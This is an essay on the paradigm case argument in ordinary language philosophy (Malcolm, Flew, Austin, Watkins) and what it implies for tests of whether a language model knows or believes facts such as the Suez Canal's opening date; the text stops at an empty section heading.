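# The paradigm case argument and tests of whether a language model knows or believes something

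## What is the paradigm case argument, and what is an operational criterion?

The paradigm case argument, from mid-twentieth-century British and American philosophy, is a reply to sceptics who deny that familiar things such as free choice or certain knowledge exist. Its defenders answer that everyday life contains examples of these things clear enough to teach a child what the words mean, and that no theory could show all of the examples to be mistakes. The argument bears on what entitles people who test artificial intelligence today to say that a system "knows" or "believes" something.

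Suppose two evaluators ask a language model when the Suez Canal opened, and it correctly answers 1869. The first evaluator concludes that the model knows the date, because this is what people call knowing a date. The second has the same transcript but disagrees. He says the model produced a likely continuation of the question, and might well answer 1859, the year digging began, if they worded the question differently.

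A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the program is good at predicting the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and the strongest current models can work through long tasks with little help. Nobody types the date of the canal's opening into the program as a database entry, so the evaluators cannot settle their dispute by checking for one.

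They can run an evaluation, which is an organised test. Evaluators choose questions or tasks, put them to the model under fixed conditions, score the responses by a rule and draw a conclusion. The conclusion usually goes beyond the scores. Knowledge is what psychologists call a construct, a property that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from several measurements. To infer it from the scores, evaluators need an operational criterion, which is a stated procedure and pass mark for deciding whether the term applies. The two evaluators might agree, for instance, to ask the Suez question in ten different wordings and to credit the model with knowing the date if at least nine of the answers are right.

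The British driving test has the same structure. Its criterion is that a candidate commits no serious or dangerous fault and no more than fifteen minor ones. Its construct, the ability it is meant to measure, is driving safely. The test can misjudge that ability, since some good drivers fail because of nerves and some bad ones pass by luck. The degree to which a test measures its construct is its construct validity. Anyone can check whether a candidate or a model has met a criterion, but somebody had to choose the criterion first, and the second evaluator can fairly ask why nine right answers out of ten should amount to knowing. The first evaluator can reply that this is simply what people call knowing, which is an appeal to a paradigm case.

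### How the argument runs

A paradigm case of X is an example so clear that one could use it to teach the word "X", or say "that's an X if anything is". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments* compares such examples with the International Prototype of the Kilogram, the lump of platinum kept near Paris that defined the kilogram until 2019. Nobody could sensibly have denied then that the lump weighed a kilogram, and defenders of the paradigm case argument think a sceptic who denies the clear cases of X makes a similar mistake. The comparison is imperfect because no official body decided what counts as a clear case of seeing or choosing something.

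Donnellan (1967), in *Paradigm-Case Argument*, illustrates the argument with a sceptic who has learned that seeing depends on light waves and concludes that nobody ever sees a material object. The defender first points out that if the sceptic is right, nobody sees the table they are working at. The defender then describes an ordinary situation, with good light, healthy open eyes and the table directly in front. Donnellan grants that people's confidence in such a situation would prove little by itself, because confident people are sometimes wrong. So the defender adds a claim about language, that this is just what English speakers call "seeing a table" and that a parent could use it to teach the phrase.

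If the sceptic means "see" in its usual sense, he is refusing to apply the word to the situation it stands for. If he means it in some special sense, he may be right, but then he no longer contradicts anybody, and his conclusion is no longer shocking. The defender reaches this result without examining the sceptic's reasons. Critics found this suspiciously quick, and one called the argument a "remarkably economical device for resolving complex philosophical disputes".

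### Malcolm and the words that somebody has to show you

The term "paradigm case argument" refers to two different arguments. The earlier one comes from Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who had studied at Cambridge under G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein. His essay "Moore and Ordinary Language" appeared in Schilpp's *The Philosophy of G. E. Moore* (1942). Moore often answered sweeping denials with everyday facts. When told that there are no material things, he would hold up his hands. Malcolm wanted to explain why such answers work.

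Malcolm concedes that "There's a ghost" can have an accepted use in English even if there have never been any ghosts, because people can learn the word from a description. But he thought that people can learn some other expressions only by meeting real instances. His examples include "to the left of", "above", "earlier" and "later", and also "it is certain that" when applied to matters of fact. People have learned to use "to the left of", so there must have been cases in which one thing really was to the left of another. A philosopher who says that space is unreal, and means that nothing is ever to the left of anything, must therefore be wrong. If the claim were true, the philosopher could not have understood it.

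The philosopher might reply that the phrase contains a hidden contradiction and so, like "round square", could not describe anything. Malcolm answered that an expression people use to describe things cannot be self-contradictory. Even "it is and it isn't", said in reply to "Is it raining?", describes a mist too light to count as rain and too heavy to count as dry weather. Donnellan was less sure, and suggested that everyday talk of time machines or the transmigration of souls might turn out to contain a contradiction.

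Malcolm's argument applies only to words that people must learn by being shown examples. Colour words are the usual candidates, but Donnellan objected that a teacher could explain even "red" with objects that merely look red, as long as the pupil does not find out. "Free will" is a much worse candidate, because a speaker can define it without settling whether anything fits the definition. An evaluator using this form of the argument to support a claim about "knows" would have to show that nobody can explain the verb in other words, and philosophers since Plato have offered such explanations, with mixed success.

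### Flew's bridegroom

The British philosopher Antony Flew eventually developed a form of the argument that does not need the restriction. In 1955, writing about free will, he argued that one can teach the phrase "of his own freewill" by pointing to a man who, "under no social pressure, marries the girl he wants to marry". He concluded that, because such cases give the phrase its meaning, no argument could ever prove that nobody acts freely.

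The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds two errors in this early version. Flew claimed that people must learn the phrase from examples, which is too strong, and within two years he said only that they can. He also claimed that the examples must really occur for anyone to use them to explain the phrase. But people can learn it as well from an invented bridegroom as from a real one, and Flew himself named no actual husband. The story would still explain what "of his own free will" means in a world where parents arranged every marriage and no bridegroom fit the phrase. The philosopher Diego Marconi makes the same point with miracles. Most people would call turning water into wine a miracle, but that doesn't refute a sceptic who doubts that it ever happened.

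By 1982 Flew had separated the question of what happens from the question of what to call it. His argument then has two premises:

1. There are cases in which a man loves a woman, wants her as his wife and marries her, and nobody has threatened, pressed or forced him into it.
2. Such cases are paradigm cases of free action.

These premises imply that there are free actions. Common experience supports the first premise. The second relies on how English speakers talk: they say that this bridegroom married of his own free will, but they don't say it of a man whose father-in-law forced him to marry at gunpoint. The argument doesn't require free action to be indefinable, so in principle it can be applied to any word, including "knows" and "believes". For a language model, the first premise would describe something that models plainly do, and the second would be that doing it is a clear case of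 knowing. The evaluators with the Suez transcript agree about the first premise and disagree about the second.

### The fox and the wolf

The second premise relies on what people ordinarily say. It is reasonable to ask why that should matter, since people once ordinarily said that the earth was flat. Malcolm's distinction between two ways of being wrong defends his slogan, "ordinary language is correct language", against such examples.

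In one version of his example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts, Jones and Smith spot an animal in distant bushes. Jones says it is a wolf and Smith says it is a fox. The animal comes out, and Jones sees that it is a fox. He was wrong about the animal, but he knew what "wolf" meant. People who said that the earth was flat made the same kind of mistake. They used "flat" correctly to describe what they expected, which was that a ship that kept sailing west would come to an edge.

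In the different case that Malcolm himself describes in Schilpp's volume, two people see an animal clearly and up close and agree about all its features, yet one calls it a fox and the other a wolf. Looking again won't help them, and at least one of them is using the wrong word. Suppose the one who says "wolf" also admits that everybody calls this sort of animal a fox, but insists that everybody is speaking incorrectly. Malcolm thought this absurd, because once the facts are settled, speaking correctly consists in using the word as other speakers use it. Similarly, it would make no sense for a chess player to call the rule for bishops incorrect, though they could complain that it makes the game dull.

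The slogan means that where nobody is mistaken about the facts, the ordinary word is the right one, so it does not make popular opinions true. "Ordinary" also includes specialists' uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Language Philosophy* gives the example of "empty space", which means a vacuum to a physicist and a room without furniture to most other people, and counts both uses as ordinary as long as it is clear which one the speaker means. This breadth is a weakness as well as a strength. Davies, in *How to Use (Ordinary) Language Offensively*, objects that the slogan offers no way to choose between two accepted uses, and notes that Malcolm later called his 1942 remarks "dubious".

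Malcolm's distinction helps with the two evaluators, who could be having either kind of disagreement. If the second one expects the model to say 1859 when the wording changes, they disagree about a fact, like Jones and Smith peering at the bushes, and more questions will settle the matter. If they have asked every question they can think of, agree about all the answers and still disagree about whether the model knows, more questions won't help. They then disagree about the word "knows", unless the second evaluator has in mind some fact about the model's inner workings, in which case the disagreement is still factual.

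### What the argument supplies

If the argument succeeds, it establishes that some Xs exist, such as free actions or facts that people know for certain. Parker Ryan (2010), a sympathetic reader, holds in *Reconsidering Ordinary Language Philosophy* that Malcolm meant something weaker, namely that paradigm cases show only that a phrase has a use in the language and leave open whether anyone ever applies it truly. This reading fits Malcolm's remarks on certainty, where he credits Moore with pointing out that people do apply "know for certain" to everyday facts. It is hard to reconcile with the passage on "to the left of", where Malcolm says that the learner needs "instances of the true application" of such words and infers that situations of that kind have existed. Flew, in any case, concludes outright that there are free actions.

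Defenders of the paradigm case argument use it only to show that a word has real instances. Max Black, who used the argument to defend both free action and causation, called the identification of paradigm cases a "jumping-off point" for working out the rules that govern a word. Flew's bridegroom loves the bride, nobody has threatened him, and he has thought the matter over. One can be sure that he acts freely without being able to say which of these features makes his action free. Alasdair MacIntyre asked about a groom who loves the bride only because of a hypnotic suggestion. Two theories of freedom that agree about Flew's bridegroom may well disagree about MacIntyre's, so Flew's example can't show which theory is right.

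If a pupil gives the date the canal opened, can say which book she got it from, and sticks to it when a friend suggests 1859, hardly anyone would deny that she knows the date. To turn this example into an operational criterion, an evaluator must decide which of the three things to score, how much weight to give each, and where to set the pass mark. The example doesn't determine these choices, but it can rule some out, because a test that implies she doesn't know the date uses the wrong criterion.

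## How did Austin and Malcolm describe the use of "know" and "believe"?

An evaluator deciding what to score in a case like the pupil's needs a closer description of how people use "know". The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave one in "Other Minds", a 1946 symposium paper reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers* (1961). The symposium was about how anyone can know that another person is angry. Austin spent the first two-thirds of his paper on easier cases, such as knowing that there is a goldfinch in the garden, and looked at what happens when someone challenges a remark of that sort.

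### "How do you know?" and "Why do you believe?"

Someone who says flatly that there is a goldfinch in the garden implies that they know it. If a listener asks "Do you know there is?", the speaker can retreat to "No, but I believe there is". A speaker who claims to know can then be asked "How do you know?", while one who claims only to believe can be asked "Why do you believe that?" Swapping the question words, as in "Why do you know?" or "How do you believe?", sounds wrong. "Be sure" and "be certain" take "why", as "believe" does.

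Poor answers to the two questions also draw different criticisms. If a speaker gives a poor reason for believing something, the challenger replies that the speaker ought not to believe it on such evidence. If a speaker gives a poor answer to "How do you know?", the challenger replies that the speaker doesn't know it. Suppose a man thinks his neighbour is a spy because she owns two telephones. His evidence is absurd, and nobody would say he knows that she is a spy. But he does believe it, and anyone who wanted to predict how he will treat her would have to take that belief into account. So an evaluator who finds that a system has bad grounds for an answer has a reason to deny that it knows the answer, but not yet a reason to deny that it believes it.

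There are exceptions. If someone blurts out a state secret, a listener may ask "How do you know?" without doubting that the speaker knows. Austin was describing what usually happens in conversation, not defining either verb.

### What it takes to know that a bittern is there

Austin next imagines telling someone that there is a bittern, a shy marsh bird with a booming call, at the bottom of the garden. Asked how he knows, he might say that he grew up in the fens, that he heard it, that the keeper reported it, or that he can tell by the booming. All of these are good answers, but they don't all answer the same question. By sorting them, Austin arrived at four things that a person must have in order to know that this is a bittern:

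1. training in surroundings where the person could become familiar with bitterns
2. an opportunity in the present case, such as being within earshot
3. a learned ability to recognise bitterns
4. success in recognising this one.

A person can lack any of these. A visitor from the city who hears the booming has the opportunity but has never learned what the sound means. A fenland keeper on holiday in Spain has the training and the ability but cannot tell what is in the garden at home. A keeper who is at home but mistakes a distant foghorn for the bird lacks only success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) condenses the list to acumen and opportunity. It adds that Austin thought human powers of recognition could fail even in the best conditions, but saw this as no reason to deny that they yield knowledge when they work.

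The keeper's report belongs on the list of good answers because people often know things at second hand. Anyone who knows today when the Suez Canal opened learned it from others. Austin said that he would cite *The Times* for the date of an election and Herodotus for the Persian defeat at Marathon, and that "know" is correct in both cases. Witnesses can be biased, mistaken or lying, but he thought that a listener is entitled to trust them unless there is a concrete reason not to, and that conversation would be impossible otherwise.

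Past experience also determines how well a person knows something, and the better they know it, the more they can do. Depending on what it is, someone who knows a thing well can recognise, describe, draw, recite or apply it. People can know a town inside out, for example, or a poem word for word. But they cannot always explain how they know something. Nearly everybody can recognise the smell of tar, but few can describe it except as the smell of tar, and some people can identify a vintage of port by its taste without being able to say what they are tasting.

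Austin distinguished between "by" and "because" in explanations of how someone knows something. Someone who recognises a goldfinch "by its red head" claims only that there is something distinctive about the head. Someone who says "because it has a red head" makes the much riskier claim that no other small British bird has a red head of any sort. Ordinary speakers accept the vaguer answer, so an evaluator who refuses to credit a system with knowledge until it can state its grounds in full asks more of it than people ask of each other.

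### Enough is enough

A challenger might still object that a red head is not enough to identify the bird, because woodpeckers have red heads too. Austin thought this objection was fair because it names something specific that is missing, which the speaker can supply by mentioning the markings around the eye. If the challenger has nothing specific in mind and just repeats "That's not enough", Austin called the objection "silly (outrageous)". His rule is that "enough is enough: it doesn't mean everything". A speaker has said enough when it is clear that, within reason and for present purposes, the bird can't be anything else.

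To count as knowing something, a person must be able to rule out a specific set of alternatives, which we can call a contrast set. For a goldfinch on a thistle in an ordinary garden, the set includes other small birds but not stuffed goldfinches. In a taxidermist's shop, it also includes stuffed goldfinches, and there are recognised ways to settle that doubt, such as waiting to see whether the bird moves. Austin rejected the philosopher's question "But is it a *real* one?" when asked with no suggestion of how the thing might be fake. He compared it to a conjurer asking a volunteer to confirm that a hat is perfectly ordinary. The volunteer agrees uneasily, not knowing what to look for.

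How much evidence is enough can also depend on the purpose, even when the alternatives stay the same. In everyday talk, someone may say "I know he's in, because his hat is in the hall". Austin remarks that only a lax court would accept the hat as proof. Similarly, someone who says that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 knows enough for a quiz, where the likely wrong answer is 1859. A historian checking whether a letter reached Port Said before the opening ceremony needs the day and the month. Evaluators who don't specify which wrong answers matter, and for what purpose, leave out something that ordinary speakers rely on.

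There is a dispute about how much Austin meant by the rule. Longworth (2016), in *Enough is Enough*, argues that Austin was stating part of a necessary condition for knowing and never said that meeting it was sufficient. The bittern conditions favour this reading, because someone may have a good reply to every challenge that anybody thinks of raising and still have got the bird wrong. On another reading, Austin held that a person can know there is a goldfinch in the garden while having no way of knowing that it isn't stuffed. That view would be awkward, because people who know one thing, and know that another follows from it, normally seem able to know the other as well.

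The rule also helps explain the old saying that if you know, you can't be wrong. Austin took this to mean that you can't say "I know it is so, but I may be wrong". If the saying required infallibility, nobody could know anything, since any human being might be mistaken about anything. A speaker can't claim to know something when there is a concrete reason to suspect a mistake in this case. The general fact that people make mistakes doesn't rule out the claim, just as the fact that machines break down is no reason to expect a good one to fail today.

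### Giving one's word

Austin compared saying "I know" to promising. Someone who says "I promise" gives other people the right to rely on the promised act, and someone who says "I know" gives them the right to rely on the fact. Austin denied that knowing belongs at the top of the scale that runs from believing to being sure to being quite sure, because nothing on that scale is higher than being quite sure. Similarly, promising is not an even firmer intention at the top of the scale that runs from hoping to fully intending.

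The difference between saying "I am sure" and "I know" is clear when the speaker turns out to be wrong. Suppose a colleague tells you that the last train leaves at 11.40, and you miss it because it left at 11.20. If she said she was sure, you were free to accept or reject her opinion, but if she said she knew, you have a grievance. So does the friend you told, because anyone who hears "I know" from a reliable person may then claim to know it at second hand. Austin also thought that refusing to accept someone's "I know" is a special kind of insult.

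"I know" and "I promise" differ in an obvious way, since a person who breaks a promise did promise, but a person who turns out to be wrong did not know. Austin thought the contrast "more apparent than real". He pointed to cases in which people hesitate over what to call an act that has misfired, such as a bigamist's second wedding or an order from someone with no authority to give one. A promise can be void in the same way, if the speaker never meant to keep it or had reason to think it impossible. These cases don't quite remove the difference, because in all of them something was already wrong when the person spoke. A man who sincerely promises to meet a train has still promised, even if a flood then stops him. But a false statement was never knowledge, however well placed the speaker seemed to be, and Austin himself accepted in a footnote that nobody can know what isn't true.

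In another footnote Austin confined the comparison to the first person singular of the present tense. When I say "I promise", I make a promise, but when I say "he promises", I only report one. In the same way, when I say "she knows", I don't give her word to anybody. This restriction matters for evaluations of language models because evaluators want to justify the sentence "the model knows the date". Anyone who asserts that sentence vouches for the date, since nobody can know a false date, but doesn't give the model's word for anything. The comparison with promising doesn't help an evaluator judge whether the sentence describes the model correctly, so the bittern conditions are more useful for that purpose.

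The comparison has problems even in the first person. The best-known objection, which philosophers associate with Peter Geach and John Searle, uses sentences that contain "I know" without asserting that the speaker knows anything. Suppose a student reasons, "If I know the date, I'll pass. I do know the date. So I'll pass." The reasoning is valid, so "I know the date" must mean the same thing both times. But the student isn't vouching for anything in the "if" clause, so vouching can't be what the words mean. "If she knows the date, she'll pass" raises the same problem for extending Austin's account to other people.

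The claim that survives is that speakers who assert "I know" outright both state something true or false and offer an assurance. Austin's wording allows both, since he says that "I know" is not a description of a mental state, "or at least not merely that". He later granted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that saying "I believe you" can be both accepting a statement and making an assertion. Whether a language model can offer such an assurance depends on its standing with its listeners, and a model that fails to offer one might still know the date.

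### Malcolm's walk in the gorge

In "Knowledge and Belief" (1952), Norman Malcolm examined "know" and "believe" by inventing a small situation and varying it. He was among the first to apply this method to the subject, according to *Justified True Belief* (Verhaegh, 2025), a history of the search for a definition of knowledge. In Malcolm's example, some friends are planning a walk in Cascadilla gorge, near Cornell University, where he taught. One of them wants to walk beside a flowing stream and worries that the gorge will be dry. Another says that it won't be.

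| What the second friend says | What they find | What Malcolm would say |
|---|---|---|
| Believes there will be water, for no particular reason | Water | The friend thought so and was right, but didn't know |
| Believes it because it rained three days ago, and water usually flows for at least that long | Water | The friend knew, or one would be inclined to say so |
| Gives the same reason, but doesn't feel absolutely sure | Water | The friend didn't know |
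| "I know", having seen plenty of water there this morning | Water | The friend knew, without any hesitation |
| The same words and the same evidence | A dry gorge | The friend believed it but didn't know |

Malcolm concluded that knowing requires a reason, confidence and truth. In the last two rows, the friend says the same thing on the same evidence, and the only difference is whether there is water in the gorge. Malcolm inferred that truth can be the only difference between knowing something and believing it, and he expected this to surprise philosophers.

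This went against a tradition at Oxford. H. A. Prichard, who had taught Austin, held that knowing and believing differ in kind, as red differs from blue, and that a person can always tell by reflection which of the two conditions they are in. Longworth finds traces of this tradition in Austin. Austin says in his lectures on perception that hoofprints, buckets of pig food and grunting noises are all evidence that there is a pig about. Once the pig walks into plain view, the onlooker can see that it is a pig, which settles the question without being a further piece of evidence.

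If Malcolm is right, an evaluator can turn a test of belief into a test of knowledge by adding checks on truth and reasons, but if Prichard is right, no added checks will do this. The difference may be smaller in practice because, as Longworth points out, one can deny that knowing is a form of believing and still accept that whoever knows something also believes it. The example of the dry gorge is evidence against Prichard's claim about reflection, because the friend who saw water that morning could have reflected all day without discovering that the stream had since dried up.

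Malcolm's requirement of confidence is the weakest of the three. A. D. Woozley, an Oxford philosopher, replied in 1953 with the example of an excellent student who is nervous about an exam and says she is very unsure of her answers. When the examiner finds that they are all correct, nobody concludes that she didn't know them. It would have been odd for her to *claim* to know, and Woozley accused Malcolm of confusing claiming to know something with knowing it. He took knowing and believing to be dispositions, or standing tendencies to act or answer in certain ways in certain circumstances. For example, he wrote that his wife knew that milk boils over easily, although she hardly ever thought of it, even when boiling milk.

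The example is convincing because the student got everything right, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. One correct answer from an equally hesitant student would be much weaker evidence of knowledge. Still, the example shows that hedging is poor evidence of ignorance when a student has a good record of answers.

### The ink-bottle

The same article by Malcolm is best known for distinguishing two senses of "know". In the weak sense, a speaker who claims to know something is prepared to let further investigation decide whether it is true. In Malcolm's example, he has just worked out in his head that 92 times 16 is 1,472. He might say that he knows this and then repeat the calculation to make sure. If he got a different answer, he would withdraw the claim.

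Someone who uses "know" in the strong sense would not count anything as evidence against what they claim to know. Malcolm used "know" this way for the claim that two and two make four, and also for the claim that there was an ink-bottle on the desk in front of him. If the bottle vanished a moment later, or his hand seemed to pass through it, he would be astonished, but he would not accept this as proof that there had been no ink-bottle. He added that he was describing his present attitude to the statement that the ink-bottle was there, and not predicting how he would react.

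Malcolm thought that philosophers had the strong sense in mind when they wrote of "perfect" or "metaphysical" certainty. A contributor to *Tulane Studies in Philosophy* (1968) complained that he did not analyse it in detail. This gap is serious because a fanatic can also refuse to count anything as evidence against a falsehood. Something besides this attitude has to distinguish Malcolm at his desk from a man who will let nothing count against his belief that his neighbour is a spy.

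People know most things, including dates, in the weak sense. The pupil is right to stick to 1869 when a friend suggests 1859, but she would be wrong to do so if historians showed her a pile of 1859 newspapers describing the opening ceremony. An evaluator who only counts how often a system changes its answer would not distinguish justified firmness from unjustified firmness.

### Odd remarks and false ones

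Malcolm had defended Moore in 1942, but by the end of the 1940s he thought Moore had misused "know" in telling an audience that he knew his hands were hands. Nobody in the lecture hall was inquiring whether Moore had hands, and Malcolm held that the concept of knowing essentially implies an inquiry under way, according to The Grice Club's *It was Malcolm who invited Grice to Cornell* (2015), a post on a blog about the philosopher Paul Grice.

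Lemos's *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition* discusses a related criticism by Ludwig Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein thought that Moore doesn't know these things, but that they "stand fast" for him, as they do for everyone else. On this account, one can neither rationally believe nor rationally doubt that one's hands exist, so their existence isn't the sort of thing one can know.

Grice replied to Malcolm that the suggestion of an inquiry is a conversational implicature, which listeners infer from a speaker's decision to make a remark and not from the meaning of the words. If a manager writes in a reference that an accountant was sober on Tuesday, readers will suspect that the accountant is usually drunk, but the sentence is still true if he was sober that day. In the same way, "I know that this is a hand" suggests that somebody has raised a doubt, but it can be true when nobody has.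 A speaker can even cancel the suggestion by saying "I know that this is a hand, and of course nobody doubts it," which is strange but not contradictory.

The reply weakens any argument that moves directly from "people wouldn't say that" to "that isn't so". Critics of ordinary language philosophy have used it against Austin too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how far they succeed, but notes that he did not simply sort remarks into those people would make and those they wouldn't. When he judged that a remark would be false, he meant more than that it would be pointless or rude. His description of the bittern largely passes this test. If people were told that a man who has never heard of bitterns knows there is one in the reeds, they would deny it rather than just find the remark unnecessary.

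Evaluators need the same distinction. Someone may object to the sentence "the model knows that two and two make four" because they think it is false, or only because they see no point in saying it, and only the first objection counts against the model.

With the act of saying "I know" set aside, several features of the two verbs remain that a test could try to capture:

- **Truth:** people can believe what is false, but they can't know it.
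- **Grounds:** someone who knows is in a position to know, through training and opportunity or through a source that others may trust, whether or not they can spell out how.
- **Discrimination:** they can tell the right answer from the alternatives that matter for the purpose at hand.
- **Range:** they can use what they know in more than one way.
- **Response to challenge:** they can meet or concede an objection that names a definite lack, and needn't give way to one that doesn't.
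- **Persistence of belief:** a believer is disposed to answer and act accordingly, even when the grounds are bad.

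## Are there clear ordinary cases of a language model knowing or believing something?

Flew's version of the paradigm case argument can be restated for language models:

1. Some models give the right year for the opening of the Suez Canal however people word the question, can support the answer with related facts, and use the year correctly in tasks that don't ask for it.
2. Anything that does this is a clear case of something that knows the year.

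If both premises are true, there is at least one fact that some models know. A model would show the last ability in the first premise if a novelist asked for comments on a chapter set in 1867 and it pointed out that her heroine could not have sailed to Bombay through the Suez Canal, which didn't open until 1869.

The first premise is easier to defend than it may look, since it requires only one fact that a model clearly knows. Millière and Buckner (2026) warn in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that trivial changes to a task can make a model's performance collapse, and that a model may do well on a test because its training data included similar questions. Anyone claiming that a model knows a whole subject would have to take both warnings seriously. But for one famous date, it takes only a few minutes to try twenty wordings on a current model and see whether its answer changes.

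The part about support is less secure. The pupil can name the book she learned the year from, but a model usually can't identify the texts it learned from, and a title it offers may be a plausible guess. It can supply a related fact, such as that the Empress Eugénie attended the opening ceremony that November. Most adults who know the year have forgotten where they learned it and can do no better, and Austin accepted that people often can't explain how they know something.

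Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend a similar argument in *Going Whole Hog*. They start by observing that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, then add principles that link one mental verb to another. One is that a system must know something about a subject if it reliably answers many different questions about that subject correctly. Another is that anything that knows something also believes it. They present these links as strong evidence, not as part of what "know" means, so there could be exceptions. The paradigm case argument is more ambitious because it aims to show that the sceptic cannot be right, and it therefore depends much more on the second premise.

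### From the pupil to the model

Flew's sceptic denied that anybody ever acts freely, but someone who doubts that models know anything can accept the pupil as a clear case of knowing and ask why the model should count as another. English speakers learned the verb "know" from what parents and teachers said about people, so a defender can use the paradigm case argument to support the ordinary claim that people know things. It doesn't follow that anyone must apply the word to a new kind of thing that resembles people in some respects.

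Speakers extend words to new things, often without deciding to. Cappelen and Dever give the example of humanoid robots. Anyone who watches one cross a room can see that it walks, and can conclude that walking doesn't require muscles. But speakers don't always extend an old word. Mays, in *Can Machines Think?* (1952), imagined a vehicle halfway between a car and a motorcycle, and expected that people would coin a new name for it. The robot counts as walking because walking is a way of moving, and the robot moves that way. To treat the model similarly, a defender would have to show that knowing a date consists only in what the pupil can do with it, which the examples alone don't establish.

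John Passmore, one of Flew's critics, granted that people naturally say the bridegroom in Flew's example acted freely, but held that they have also learned a criterion that a free action has no cause. A. J. Ayer made a similar criticism. David Papineau later argued that people apply "free will" to acts such as buying a car only because they wrongly assume that past causes don't determine those acts. Similarly, people may say that a model knows a date only because they assume there is a mind behind the answer.

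The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Flew's behalf that the critics must show that the assumption is part of the phrase's ordinary meaning. They could do so by showing that it explains when people use the phrase, or by getting speakers to acknowledge that they had it in mind. Passmore's criterion doesn't explain when people use the phrase. Love causes one bridegroom to say "I do" and fear of a shotgun causes another to say it, yet people call only the first marriage free.

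This reply is weaker when applied to "know". Ordinary speakers distinguish pupils who know the date from pupils who don't, but all these pupils have minds, so the distinction can't show whether knowing requires a mind. Asking speakers what they mean is more promising. Cappelen and Dever cite a 2023 survey by Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis in which 10.5 per cent of US adults thought that ChatGPT was sentient. The result doesn't show how many people would say that ChatGPT knows things, but if far more than 10.5 per cent would, most of them can't be assuming that it is sentient. They might still be assuming that it has some other sort of mind.

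Watkins (1957), in *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, objected that Flew's reasoning would prove the existence of miracles as easily as that of free will. Suppose a village chief suddenly recovers from a grave illness, and parents teach their children the word "miracle" by pointing to him. The recovery happened and the children learn the word, but if no god intervened, there was no miracle. Watkins's other example is "spy". There are no better examples of spies than men whom fair courts have convicted of spying, yet conceivably every one of them was innocent.

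Watkins concluded that defenders of the paradigm case argument face a dilemma. If "spy" just means "someone like these convicts", it is trivially true that the convicts are spies. If the convicts only illustrate a meaning that people can grasp in some other way, any of them might turn out not to be a spy. Evaluators of language models face the same dilemma. They can stipulate that "knows the date" means giving the right answer to nine wordings out of ten, but then saying the model knows the date only restates its score. If they mean more than that, further facts could prove them wrong.

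A defender can accept this. Even the pupil's case is open to revision. If a friend was whispering the answers to her through an earpiece, she didn't know the date. Her case is clear because nobody has any reason to suspect this, and by Austin's standard the mere possibility is no objection. A sceptic about models should likewise say what might be happening that would show the model doesn't know.

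Diego Marconi's objection to the paradigm case argument leads to the same demand. He agrees that whatever people correctly call an X is an X, but he argues that what they ordinarily call an X may not be one, since they may be going by appearances. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with Malcolm's distinction between mistakes about facts and mistakes about words. People who call something an X only because it looks like one have made a factual mistake, as Jones did when he took the fox for a wolf. So if users are wrong to say that a model knows something, but aren't misusing the word, they must have some fact about the model wrong.

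It is hard to say which fact this is. Users generally don't think that a chatbot is human, and Cappelen and Dever stress that they describe it as answering and explaining while knowing that it has no body. Some users overestimate how reliable it is, but evaluators can correct that mistake by testing. The most popular candidate is that users don't realise that a model only predicts the next word. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from this that a model lacks sophisticated abilities. The inference ignores the training that developers add after the prediction stage, and it treats the task a system learned on as a complete description of what the system now does. Rejecting it removes one argument against saying that models know things, but gives no reason to say that they do.

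If no one can find a factual mistake, the dispute is about the word, and Malcolm's rule is to go by what other speakers say.

### What people say

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered whether machines can think, and called it absurd to settle the question by surveying how people use the words, as in a Gallup poll. He proposed to ask instead whether a computer could do well in an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He also predicted that by the end of the century usage would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

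Mays, who taught at Manchester, where Turing worked, replied that what mattered was how people used the words at the time, not how they might use them in 2000. He had no means of running a Gallup poll, so he consulted the Oxford English Dictionary, which contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". He concluded that "machines can think" sounds wrong because of what people mean by "machine". He thought that if a machine said it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

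This may explain why Turing's question jarred in 1952, but the difficulty comes from the word "machine", which doesn't occur in "ChatGPT knows the date". If present usage is what matters, a dictionary that was current in 1952 is poor evidence now. Mays's better argument was that it matters how an answer is produced. A man who picks the winner of the Derby by sticking a pin in the racing page hasn't exercised any judgement. The comparison would fit a model that got the date right once, but not one that gets it right however the question is worded and identifies the error in the novelist's chapter, because random picks would not keep turning out right.

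Much of today's usage matches Turing's forecast. Cappelen and Dever list headlines and posts in which ChatGPT answers questions, explains, guesses and makes bold assertions. They also cite a 2024 study of more than 600,000 research papers, in which Cheng and colleagues found that authors increasingly describe their systems in human terms, most of all in papers about language models. But none of the listed headlines and posts describes ChatGPT as knowing or believing anything. The closest is a report that it "assumes" an employee's gender when it writes feedback. Cappelen and Dever need their linking principle to infer "knows" from "answers", and a sceptic would dispute that principle.

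In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people this question. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. The groups were small, and the computer scientists who said that models now know things outnumbered those who denied it by about one person. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities can know things.

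More than half of the philosophers denied that models know anything, which would be surprising if a model were as clear a case of knowing as the pupil. However, the survey is an imperfect guide to ordinary usage. Fierro and colleagues also asked the respondents to rate five definitions of knowledge, which may have encouraged them to answer as theorists. Their question was about models in general, and a philosopher who answers "no" may still say at home that ChatGPT knew which fuse had blown. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

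### Whether a fluent speaker needs a survey

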